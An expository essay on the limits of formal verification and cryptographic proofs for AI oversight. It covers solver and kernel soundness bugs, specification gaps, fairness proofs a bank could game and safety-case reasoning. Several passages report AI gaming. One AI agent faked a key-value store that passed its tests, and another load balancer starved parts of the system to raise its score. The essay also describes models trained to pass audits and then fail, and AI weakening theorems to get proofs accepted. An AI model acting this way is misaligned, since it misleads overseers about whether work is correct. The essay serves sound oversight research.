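Formal verification can help here by proving that each input allows only one output, but that means trusting another tool. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced check in cvc5, a solver that many people use to verify zero-knowledge programs. The bug could have invalidated the results of such verification. TBTL found it while testing its own verifier and fixed it.

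The cryptographic assumptions are different because nobody has proved them. If someone found a practical way to make two files with the same hash, a company could publish one commitment and later claim that it referred to either of two models. People are confident this won't happen because experts' attacks have failed for years.

Most proof systems let the prover calculate the checker's random questions by hashing, on the assumption that the result is as good as random. In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that this assumption fails for one well-known type of proof system, whatever hash function the designers choose. They constructed a program for which the system accepts a proof of a false result. They also showed how to rewrite any program so that it behaves exactly as before, but the system accepts a proof of a wrong output.

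The attack works only if the attacker can choose the program. A regulator should therefore be wary of equations a developer wrote specially, even if tests show they give the right answers. Having a public tool generate the equations from an agreed description of the model would be safer.

Some proof systems also need a one-off setup that uses a secret random number. Anyone who keeps the number can prove false statements. Usually, many people each contribute part of the secret, so the setup is safe if at least one of them destroys their part. This does not help if the public parameters that the setup produces are wrong. In 2018 a cryptographer at the company behind the digital currency Zcash found that its parameters contained extra values, which an attacker could have used to create counterfeit coins.

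The checker also needs the right key. If a bank's software still has the key for last year's payment rule, it will accept valid proofs that payments followed last year's rule. Anyone with the source code can regenerate the key and compare it with the one in use, but someone has to do this after each update.

### Where the bugs were

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several servers. Their developers had proved that the servers follow the protocol, the rules for keeping the copies consistent when machines crash or messages go missing. Such protocols are notoriously hard to program correctly.

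The search took more than eight months and turned up 16 bugs.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashes when a request arrives in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reports success although the prover has crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | The specification permits a server to carry out one request twice |
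| The verified protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make a server crash or hang. One of these crashes happened when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind and code generated from a verified function ran out of memory, because the proof did not cover memory use.

The most alarming case involved two small mistakes in IronFleet's tools. The project supplied a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed whenever it started. A second program was supposed to read the prover's messages and stop if anything had gone wrong. It read only the first message, which reported no errors, and missed the next, which reported the crash, so it passed every program, including one containing a false assertion.

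For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues examined a year of bug reports for four similar systems without proofs. They sampled 555 bugs and found 12 in the protocols, with at least one protocol bug in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger, have many more features and users, and got their bug reports in a different way.

The comparison of protocol bugs is still good evidence that the proofs worked. A mistake in verified code survives only if a mistake in the specification or the verifier happens to hide it. But protocol bugs were only about 2% of the bugs reported in the unverified systems. Seventy per cent were in storage and management tools, much of which was missing from the prototypes or unverified. So a proof about the hardest part of a system may not prevent most of the everyday faults.

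Fonseca and colleagues also built tests for the unverified edges of such systems. The tests duplicate and reorder network messages, interrupt writes to disk and simulate operating system errors. They would have found 13 of the 16 bugs. Verifying the core and testing the edges is much less work than testing everything, since the connecting code at the edges is usually a few hundred lines long.

### The record of CompCert

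Compilers allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can give them all the same programs. Yang and colleagues wrote a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. A compiler whose result differed from the others probably had a bug.

Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Each commercial compiler they tried produced wrong code within a few hours.

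Testing found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in a part that nobody had verified. One program compared −1 with a number that was either 0 or 1, and the compiled version treated −1 as the larger. The omission in the PowerPC model caused two more bugs, and there were also a handful of crashes. The verified middle part of CompCert, which rearranges programs to make them faster, had none of the wrong-code bugs found in the same part of every other compiler tested.

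CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the compiler. Yang and colleagues tested the new version for the equivalent of six years on one processor and found no case where it produced wrong code.

This is the strongest evidence that proofs make software more reliable. CompCert has some advantages unrelated to its proof, since it handles only part of the C language and is much smaller than GCC or LLVM. Sun, Zhang and Su (2016), in *Toward understanding compiler bugs in GCC and LLVM*, studied about 50,000 bugs in those two compilers, a number that partly reflects their size and many users. But size alone hardly explains why bugs that took hours to find in other compilers did not appear in CompCert in six years of computing time.

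### Verified cryptography with unverified edges

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities that escaped formal verification in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code. In one case, different versions of the code ordered the bytes in a number differently, which caused real decryption failures in the part of Signal that protects messages against future quantum computers. In another, a counter overflowed, so the code reused a number that should be different for every message.

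Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, also examined the verified part of libcrux. Its *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports two errors in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key, and one in a correctness proof that the documentation describes as complete. The series also says that Cryspen, which develops libcrux, acknowledged only two of six earlier vulnerabilities and described one of them as a bug in an unverified wrapper around verified code. That may be a good defence of the proof, but it doesn't help users much, because they run the wrapper too.

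A tool called hax translates Libcrux's Rust code into F*, the language of the proofs. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) argues that some of the translation's 35 phases can distort details that matter for security. The proof may then hold for the F* version but not for the Rust program that people use.

The older library HACL* seems to have a better record. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* says it has 135,000 lines of low-level code, generated from 245,000 lines of verified source, and reports "several bugs" in nine years of use. That is few for so much code, but the developers counted the bugs themselves, and a hostile reviewer might find more.

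The 13 vulnerabilities show that calling a library "verified" can mislead people about how much of it a proof covers. No study has tested libcrux and an unverified library with equal effort, so we can't tell from these vulnerabilities whether verification made libcrux safer than unverified libraries.

### Proofs that nobody reads

In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis objected to formal verification mainly because they thought people would have no good reason to believe proofs about programs. Mathematicians, they argued, come to trust a theorem by reading its proof, explaining it to colleagues, looking for simpler versions and using the result in their own work, which usually exposes errors. They thought proofs about programs were too long and tedious for anyone to do this.

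The prediction that nobody would read the proofs was right. At 200 lines an hour, one person working full-time would need about eight years to read the three million lines of proof about Signal. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes directing a small team of AI agents that, in five weeks, designed and partly verified a system from application software down to a simple processor. As a deliberate policy, no human reviewed any of the proofs.

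But a proof checker can check the reasoning, which DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis thought only readers could do, and it checks line two million as reliably as the first. It misses few of the accidental errors that are common in proofs on paper. People still have to examine the checker, the definitions and the theorem. For the Signal proofs, reading the definitions and processor model would take about 130 hours at the same speed.

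The Lean community now treats Lean's kernel much as mathematicians treat an important theorem. People write their own versions, try to break it and publish what they find. The three critics said formal proofs would lack this process, but the community applies it to one program instead of thousands of proofs.

Their objection still partly applies when a false theorem is unsurprising. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture would immediately attract suspicion, because mathematicians would be astonished if the conjecture were false. A false proof that a company's server never leaks data would confirm what everyone expected, so the error might go unnoticed in a regulator's files for years.

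Hickey's project shows how easily confidence in a checker can go too far. Hickey calls the kernel an "incorruptible referee" and says that it makes recording an incorrect proof structurally impossible. That claim was too strong, because Lean's developers fixed both of the July kernel bugs during those five weeks, although there is no sign that any of Hickey's proofs exploited them. The kernel also could not check every step from the design to the finished chip. Other tools covered the remaining steps, and the three checkers involved gave conflicting results twice before the agents found out why.

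### Is formal verification itself verifiable?

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, brings the argument up to date. Keles works on software testing and is optimistic about formal methods, but is not reassured on hearing that a system is "formally verified". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A bug report claims that *some* input makes a program fail. Anyone can try the input and see.
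2. A theorem claims that the program behaves correctly for *every* input. Nobody can confirm that by watching it run.
3. A checker can confirm the proof, but people must confirm the definitions, the models and the checker.
4. A mistake in any of these can make the whole result worthless.
5. So a claim of formal verification is much harder for an outsider to confirm than a bug report.

This is correct, but it compares a strong claim with a weak one. A bug report shows that a program is faulty. Without a proof, someone who wants evidence that a program has no faults of a certain kind would have to rely on testing, and a long list of passed tests is also hard for an outsider to judge.

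Keles's more original point is about reputation. When experts spent years on seL4 and CompCert, people assumed the theorems were worth proving. Other researchers reviewed the work closely and built on it, but there were still bugs. An AI system, unlike those experts, has no career to risk by proving something trivial. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold. The number of people who can read a specification has not grown nearly as much.

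The amount of review work depends on whether the theorems share their definitions. The no-crash theorems all use the same models of a processor and an operating system, so experts can review those models once for all the proofs. Only the harness differs, and somebody has to read each one. A company that writes new definitions for each product creates far more work for its reviewers.

Hickey suggests reducing the reading by having the AI agents also write a simpler statement for each theorem, with Lean checking that it follows from the original. A reader who skips the full theorem still has to understand the words in the simpler statement, but can't correctly conclude more from it than the agents proved.

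Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the property proved and the assumptions the proof relies on. Doing so would have made the dispute over libcrux much shorter. It would also suit contracts and regulations, where a proof of almost any property could satisfy a requirement to use "verified software".

The past record may not be a good guide to proofs from AI systems. The bugs in CompCert and the distributed systems were honest mistakes, which survive only if they happen to fall into a gap in the checking. An AI system that is rewarded for getting proofs accepted could look for those gaps. In seven weeks of 2026, people using AI publicised three ways to make Lean accept a false theorem. They reported what they found, and Lean's developers fixed it. A regulator can't count on the next person or AI system to report a flaw, so it should recheck important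 proofs whenever a checker changes and use at least one checker that the developer did not choose.

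## Does the proved statement answer the overseer's question?

A regulator who rechecks a developer's proof with two good checkers has strong evidence that the theorem follows from its definitions, but it may still be the wrong theorem. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, calls a specification's fit with its purpose "entirely separate" from whether a program meets the specification. For most software, that fit depends on the world outside the program, so a better language or tool can do little to improve it. People can get a specification wrong by mistake, or they can deliberately choose a statement that is true but doesn't answer the regulator's question.

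### Why the specification is now the bottleneck

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, used a couple of short prompts to have Claude describe a software kit in formal language, and got 16 proposed changes that fixed real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the formal-methods company Runtime Verification, welcome this result but point out that it doesn't show whether the code is correct. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

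Their company sells expertise of this kind, but their example is convincing. Suppose several parts of a program share a queue of jobs. The theorem to be proved depends on whether jobs must leave in the order they arrived, whether one stuck part may hold up the others, and what should happen if memory runs out. Somebody has to decide these things before anyone can prove the queue correct.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which people overlooked something much more basic. An AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the values. The test program had generated them by a predictable procedure, and the agent's version used the same procedure to regenerate them on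 request.

A proof might not have caught this. Suppose the test always saves the value f(k) under the name k, and the specification requires each request for k to return the value last saved under that name. A program that calculates f(k) on demand meets the specification in every run the model allows, because none of those runs saves a different value under k.

Krentsel and colleagues distinguish the specification gap, which they call the requirement gap, from a "model gap" between the assumed environment and the real one. Both contributed here. The researchers admit that they hadn't thought to specify that the store must keep whatever its users supply, and the test data were unrealistically predictable. In another case, only the specification was at fault. A program had to balance the work among the parts of an AI model, and it improved its score by giving some parts no work.

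A proof closes a third gap, which arises when tests miss a case where the program breaks its own specification. But Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify that the other two are closed for a system that operates in a changing world. People often discover what they want only when they see a particular case. A company might not realise that large refunds need a manager's approval until its AI agent has paid out the first four-figure one. Any more detailed description of the system's surroundings is also a model, and it too may leave something out.

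Small, closed problems are an exception. For a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, the specification can require the output to be (x + y) mod 256 for each of the 65,536 pairs of inputs. If only the output matters, that specification is complete. Speed, heat and power use would need their own specifications.

Like Fetzer's argument about physical machines, this one rules out certainty but leaves open how large the gap is in a given case. The question "Are these the weights that the company committed to in August?" is nearly as clear-cut as the adder, but "Does this bank treat borrowers fairly?" is not.

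### When AI also writes the specification

AI could write both specifications and proofs, but it makes mistakes that are hard to notice. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from FaithformBench, a test of systems that translate mathematics into formal language. The input was a deliberately false step, which said that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. One system translated the step into a Lean theorem in which x is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on).

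No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so the theorem has a valid proof, and it would still have one if 51 were replaced with 52. Every specially trained system in the test made silent changes of this kind, and the systems that were best at translating true statements made the most.

Such a condition is harder to spot in a long theorem about software. For example, a theorem might establish that no customer's prompt can affect another customer's reply, provided that the server never has two customers' requests in memory at once. On a busy server this condition is false nearly all the time, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing there.

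Other research that Tolmach and Klaus cite suggests that the problem is common. One AI agent wrote formal statements of graduate-level mathematics that Lean could process 89.5% of the time, but only 60.5% meant what they should. So about a third of the statements Lean could process were wrong. In another test, leading AI models wrote descriptions of real systems that scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the code. When asked to describe how the database etcd uses Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent, Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with etcd.

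Training can make this worse. If developers reward an AI system for completing proofs, it may learn to weaken the theorem instead of reporting a bug.

AI reviewers can help, but having many of them helps less than one might expect. In one study of AI-written specifications, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures. Krentsel and colleagues explain that reviewers who work from the same documents can miss the same problems. Ten reviewers could compare the agent's key-value store with its requirements and find nothing wrong, because the requirements did not include keeping the users' data.

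### How to test a specification

Suppose an AI company has a rule that a copy of a model's weights may leave its servers only after two employees approve. A programmer specifies that if the program releases a copy, the list of approvals has at least two entries. This specification is wrong because one employee could approve twice.

Someone who knows what the rule is for might notice this by reading the specification. That is easy with one line and much harder with the 26,000 lines of definitions and processor model behind the proofs about Signal. People also tend to be better at judging particular cases than general rules, so it helps to write down some cases with the expected results:

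| Approvals | What the company wants | What the specification allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | Release | Release |
| Ana | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ana, Ana | Refuse | Release |

The last row reveals the mistake. Testers should also look for at least one case that satisfies all of a theorem's conditions, which would have exposed the problem with the theorem about 3ˣ = 5. They should also check that the specification requires the program to do something, because a program that never released weights, even when Ana and Ben had both approved, would meet this one.

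In mutation testing, an engineer deliberately breaks a program that has a valid proof and tries to prove it again. For example, the program might refuse a second approval from the same person. If the engineer deletes that check and the proof still succeeds, the specification does not cover it. Google's researchers used a similar idea when they restored two old bugs in Signal. Software can make many such changes automatically, but people have to judge the ones that can still be proved. If a change only reorders the log entries, the specification may have left the order open on purpose.

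Two teams can also write specifications independently from the same rule, and a solver can then search for a case that one specification allows and the other forbids. If the second team requires approvals from two *different* people, the solver will find Ana's double approval. But this method finds only disagreements. If the rule doesn't mention approvals from people who have since left the company, both teams may overlook them.

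Some evidence suggests that specifications need this kind of testing. Researchers applied automatic checks, test proofs and mutation to the specifications of six real verified systems and found ten mistakes, at least one in each system.

Testing cannot show that every mistake is gone, so Krentsel and colleagues want the search for mistakes to continue after release. The company would first release new software to only a few users, then correct the specification whenever the people responsible reject what the software did. It would also monitor the assumptions its proofs rely on. If a proof assumes that a server has no internet connection, an alarm for unexpected connections can warn the company before any harm is visible. When no earlier decision covers a case, the AI agent should ask a person and take only reversible actions until it gets an answer.

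All this takes up the time of people with the authority to decide what counts as acceptable. A regulator needs such people on its own staff, or the developer will settle the unclear cases.

### What "proved" promised a buyer

Even if a specification is right, a buyer may think the proof covers more than it does. In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a research centre of the British Ministry of Defence, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses where a fault could kill people. The centre claimed to have proved mathematically that the chip's design matched its specification.

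The VIPER chip was described at four levels of detail, from the specification down to the logic gates, so its designers had to justify three steps. Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge formally proved the first step and later completed part of a proof for the second. The centre's engineers checked the third by systematic simulation. Cohn warned that claims about VIPER's "proof" could give people dangerous confidence in the chip.

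Charter Technologies, a small company licensed to develop VIPER products, sued the Ministry in 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. According to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the dispute, the Ministry contested the case and Charter went into liquidation before it came to court, so no judge ruled on whether the claim was a misrepresentation.

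Experts disagreed too. Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, who reviewed the work for NASA, concluded that it fell short of a formal verification of the chip. Others objected to reserving the word "proof" for formal derivations, because mathematicians and engineers had long used it for arguments that convince other experts. Even if both camps agreed on what Cohn had done, they could disagree about what a buyer was entitled to expect. The buyer of a "provably safe" AI system could end up in the same argument unless the contract lists each step from the specification to the running system and the evidence for each step.

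### When a developer benefits from the gap

The VIPER dispute could have arisen even if everyone involved was honest. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) consider what happens when an AI company is dishonest. They observe that competition tempts companies to misrepresent how well their systems perform or how responsibly they work.

Researchers have developed cryptographic and statistical methods for checking specific claims despite limited access. These methods require turning a complicated governance problem into a computation. Paris and colleagues argue that this step depends on shared assumptions the field has not examined, and that existing methods contain systematic fallacies as a result. They argue that dishonest companies can exploit these loopholes to pass the checks and gain trust they don't deserve. If they are right, a flawed check can be worse than none, because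 people would have been more suspicious of an unchecked claim.

This criticism comes from inside the field. Paris's doctoral research is mainly about how to verify claims about AI with as little trust as possible, particularly with cryptography. Paris and colleagues still support verification, but they propose a more interdisciplinary approach that develops non-technical processes as well as technical ones.

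The charge of fallacy does not apply equally to everyone. Gabbay, for instance, says openly that a certificate does not prove the policy was wise. Stating that limit is not a fallacy, but the limit can still become a loophole when the certificate reaches an official who has never read about it.

### A lender's proof of fairness

A bank that uses an AI model to decide on loans could exploit several such loopholes. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the model treats two groups of applicants, A and B, fairly. The bank commits to the model's weights and to a file of 2,000 past applications, 1,000 from each group. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof of this statement:

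In the committed file, the committed model's approval rates for A and B differ by at most 5 percentage points.

The model approves 620 applicants from A and 590 from B, a difference of 3 points, so the proof is valid. It leaves these questions open:

- Who chose the applications, and are they genuine?
- Is this the model that decides on real loans?
- Does the difference in approval rates capture the harm?

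The choice of applications can change the result completely. Say the model approves 80% of group B's applicants with high incomes and 30% of the others. If 30% of the group's applicants have high incomes, the overall approval rate is

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30% = 45%.

The bank puts more of the richer applicants in its file, so that 58% have high incomes. The rate in the file is then

0.58 × 80% + 0.42 × 30% = 59%.

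If group A's rate really is 62%, the true difference is 17 points, although every number in the proof is correct.

Choosing the applications at random would prevent this trick but leave some doubt. With 1,000 applicants per group, the margin of error for the difference is about 4 points at 95% confidence. A 3-point difference in the file could therefore reflect a true difference of 7 points, which is over the limit. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 18,000 applicants per group.

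The bank could also train a model to behave well in the audit and badly afterwards. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a company can do this by engineering the training data. In one demonstration, a model certified as more than 99% accurate on the audit data was less than 30% accurate on fresh data from the same source. The attack works without breaking the cryptography, because most such schemes certify only how a model behaves on a fixed set of audit data. Luck and colleagues propose stricter security definitions and a protocol that provably meets them.

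In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Nicolas Papernot, who worked on that research, argues that regulators can trust the result of an audit run within a cryptographic protocol because the protocol prevents anyone from falsifying the evidence. That is true only if the proved statement answers the regulator's question. The bank with the selected file falsified nothing, but the regulator would be wrong to treat its result as an answer to the question about fairness.

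The proof also doesn't show which model the bank uses for real loan decisions. The bank could link each decision to the committed weights with a further proof, but this would not reveal changes outside the model. For example, if the model only gives each applicant a score and employees set the pass mark, the employees could raise it at branches where most applicants belong to group B.

Even a proof about every real decision would cover only approval rates. The bank might still charge group B higher interest or discourage its members from applying. It could also meet the limit by choosing group B's borrowers at random, which would give loans to some people who couldn't repay and deny them to others who could. But a bank that approved exactly the people who would repay would break the rule if 70% of group A and 50% of group B would repay.

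Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that such statistics have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and that an algorithm's harms depend on the organisation that uses it and the politics around it. This is a good reason not to treat the 5-point limit as a definition of fairness. A gap of 17 points would still justify a closer look at how the bank treats group B, though it would not prove that the bank is unfair.

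### A limit that is easy to measure

Choosing a measure is also difficult when the rule is about AI itself. If AI companies agreed to limit their models' capabilities, they would need a way to measure them. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

Perplexity is calculated from the same probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ as the test score of Liang and colleagues, those that the model gave to the words that actually came next:

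1 ÷ ⁿ√(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ).

A model that gave two words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 has a perplexity of √8, or about 2.8, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a *minimum* perplexity.

Perplexity is an attractive measure because it is exact, and a developer could prove its model's perplexity cryptographically. But it misses much of what makes a model capable, such as whether it can plan and finish a long task. A limit on perplexity could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results and can add abilities that perplexity doesn't reflect.

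A developer could game the limit by changing the model so that it halves every probability and spreads the other half evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The two probabilities in the example fall to about 0.25 and 0.125, and the perplexity doubles to about 5.7. A proof of the higher perplexity would be valid, but a system that always chooses the most likely word would give exactly the same replies as before, because that word hasn't changed.

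Companies could ban this trick, but they would have to anticipate others. Developers normally have little reason to make the perplexity look worse than it is, because they want their models to predict text well, but a limit would give them a reason to do so.

### The case for narrow claims

Defenders of cryptographic proofs can accept these criticisms and still point out that a narrow true claim rules out some lies. The bank cannot report a difference of 3 points if its file shows 20, and it cannot secretly replace the file or the model after a complaint. The regulator no longer has to argue about whether the bank invented the figure, and can ask how it chose the applications.

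*Position: AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) makes a similar argument for standard risk documents that software can check. It distinguishes *integrity*, which cryptographic attestations can guarantee, from *truthfulness*, which needs outside checks. The attestations would provide a "minimum verifiable baseline", to which regulators could add audits and spot checks. The proposal goes too far in claiming that regulators would then need to trust only the integrity of the verification chain, because an intact chain would not reveal that the bank had selected its richer applicants.

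Even a modest baseline would improve on current practice. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from public documents by 12 AI developers and found that only 21% were directly verifiable from the information released with them. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* assessed 412 claims from model descriptions and evaluation reports and rated 38.1% of them as well supported, but only 26.3% of the safety claims. These percentages depend on how each researcher scored the claims, but both suggest that readers often cannot check what they are told. A developer that had to prove a claim would first have to state exactly what it was claiming.

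A narrow proof can also answer part of a larger question. Brundage and colleagues wanted AI developers to be able to verify that their competitors follow best practices rather than cut corners. No single theorem could show that, but a proof that a rival serves the same model it sent for safety testing would rule out one way of cutting corners.

Officials may mistake a narrow proof for a broad one. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that people routinely treat informative but incomplete evidence about AI as more conclusive than it is. It calls for regulators to set honest limits on the assurance they demand. It also suggests that by 2028 a developer's submission under EU law could include a certificate from a 72-hour audit on protected hardware. Among other things, the certificate would report the performance of a probe, a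 simple detector that reads a model's internal activity. Officials would still need to ask what the probe was supposed to detect and who chose the examples used to test it.

The effect of a proof also depends on what it replaces. If a law exempted every lender with a valid fairness proof from inspection, the bank with the carefully selected file would benefit. The same cryptography would help the regulator check that bank if the regulator wrote the statement to be proved, drew the applications at random after the bank had committed to its model, and kept the right to inspect how the bank makes its decisions.

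## How much confidence does a proof add to a safety case?

Even a valid proof of the right statement settles only part of what a regulator has to decide. The rest depends on tests, inspections and expert judgement. Engineers who build aircraft controls or nuclear shutdown systems combine such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the claim is about safety, they call it a safety case.

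### A small assurance case

The company with the two-approval rule for model weights could make this claim about the coming year:

No copy of the weights will leave the servers unless two different employees have approved it.

The table breaks this claim into subclaims. The last column gives defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the case.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
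| Copies can leave only through the release program | Hired testers spent two weeks looking for another way out and found none | Somebody could carry out a disk |
| The program releases a copy only after two different accounts have approved it | A formal proof about the compiled program | The proof may be about an older version |
| Only an account's owner can use it to approve | Staff log in with a physical security key | An employee could lend the key to a colleague |

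The company has to answer each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. It can compare hashes to show that the proof covers the program in use, and require a fingerprint as well as a key. It might search people leaving the data centre and accept the small chance that someone will still smuggle out a disk.

Even if all three subclaims are true, the main claim does not follow, because an employee with two accounts could approve twice. The company must add a fourth subclaim, that every account belongs to a different current employee, and support it, perhaps by comparing the accounts with the payroll. The formal proof cannot reveal this problem because it covers only what the program does with accounts.

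The data a program reads can also undermine evidence about its code. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty configuration file caused outages on 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. According to Shaw's summary of the company's initial analysis, CrowdStrike had validated the program months earlier and released only data that night. A proof about the release program would help just as little if somebody added a false account to the list it reads.

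Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, proposed a stricter method that would expose the gap with the two accounts. Each step of the argument should be deductive, so that the main claim must be true if all its subclaims are, and the people who build the case must explicitly consider counterclaims. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider an argument finished only when nobody can think of new information that would change the conclusion.

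Under this method, assessors also ask how much a piece of evidence adds to their confidence, and whether it would fit the opposite claim just as well. Suppose the company is 80% sure at first that there is no other way out of its servers, and that the hired testers would miss an existing one 30% of the time. Their failure to find one raises its confidence to

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 93%.

If they would miss it 90% of the time, the same result raises its confidence only to 82%.

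### How far can testing go?

For some systems, testing alone can provide strong evidence. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider it feasible to measure failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000 uses. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. The tests must be a random sample of what the system will meet in real use, and the testers need a reliable way to recognise a failure.

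An AI model's behaviour is harder to sample because nobody knows which prompts people will send next year, attackers choose theirs deliberately, and a model that detects a test may behave differently during it.

Aircraft need much lower failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby explain the usual target with a fleet of 100 planes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours. Suppose each plane has ten critical systems, each with ten kinds of failure that could cause a crash. To keep the expected number of such failures over the fleet's lifetime to about one, each kind must occur less than once in a billion hours.

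Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of operation without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one machine, or 340 years for a thousand machines running at once.

Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the failure rates required of life-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the most demanding requirements often lie near or beyond the limits of the state of the art. Butler and Finelli's often-quoted figure of 114,000 years of testing is about one billion hours, which gives less than 95% confidence.

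Engineers need much less testing if they already have good reason to believe that the software has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe how this works in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. If a system has run for n hours without a failure, and nothing was known beforehand about its failure rate, a standard calculation puts the chance of another m failure-free hours at n ÷ (n + m). That is 50% for the next n hours, but only 9% for the next 10n.

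Now suppose that, before the test, a proof and other analysis had made the engineers 95% sure that the software had no faults. After the test, the chance that it survives the next 10n hours is at least 96%, whatever the failure rate would be if it had faults. Most of this confidence comes from the analysis, because the chance was already at least 95% before the test. If the 95% figure is too optimistic, the 96% figure is too optimistic as well.

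Bloomfield and Rushby suggest building confidence in stages. An aircraft type might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, which would require about 10,000 hours of testing beforehand. Each year without a failure then supports confidence in the next. The method assumes the future resembles the past, and they warn that software updates can break this assumption. An AI company that replaces its model every few months would have to start again each time, or show that experience with the old model applies to the new one.

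### Possibly perfect software

A proof seems to offer certainty, whereas regulators usually want to know how often something will fail. Bev Littlewood, a reliability researcher at City University in London, connected the two by treating a proof as evidence that the software is "possibly perfect". Perfect software never has a critical failure, however long people use it. Meeting the specification does not make software perfect, because software built to a wrong specification can still fail.

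Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, derives a simple formula. Perfect software adds nothing to the chance of failure, so

chance of failure = chance that the software is imperfect × chance that it fails if it is imperfect.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a program is imperfect, and that an imperfect version would fail on 1 in 1,000 uses. The chance of failure on any one use is then 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

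The assessor needs a credible estimate of each factor to use the formula. An assessor who cannot estimate how often an imperfect version would fail should cautiously assume that it always fails, and the formula then supports only a 1 in 100 chance of failure. The assessor's doubts about the two factors must also be unrelated. Suppose there is an even chance that the engineers misunderstood the requirements. If they did, the program has a 1 in 50 chance of being imperfect and would then fail on 1 in 500 uses. If they didn't, both numbers are close to zero. The averages are still about 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, which multiply to 1 in 100,000, but the true chance of failure is about 2 in 100,000.

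The chance of imperfection is hard to estimate. In Rushby's experience, the biggest worry is a formal statement that does not mean what people think it means. Gaps in what the proof covers come next, and faults in the proof tool are a much smaller worry. Rushby suggests that careful assessors could get the chance down to about 1 in 10,000 each for a wrong statement and for gaps, and 1 in 100,000 for the tool.

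These figures were meant for small, simple programs. They look optimistic for anything larger, because researchers have found mistakes in the specifications of verified systems. Littlewood and Rushby later used 1 in 100 as the total probability of imperfection and admitted that nobody had experience making such estimates. Supporting even that figure from a track record, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 comparable verified programs that had all turned out to be free of critical faults.

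### Two systems are better than one

Littlewood and Rushby mainly apply the idea to a pair of systems, either of which can prevent an accident. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for a believable claim of perfection, so it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 emergencies. The secondary system uses simple hard-wired circuits, and either system can shut down the reactor.

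Multiplying the failure rates would be wrong for two ordinary programs. Suppose 1% of emergencies are difficult, and each program fails on 10% of those and never on the rest. Each then fails once in 1,000 emergencies overall. They both fail in 1% of the difficult emergencies, which is 1 in 10,000 of all emergencies. Multiplying the failure rates would give 1 in a million.

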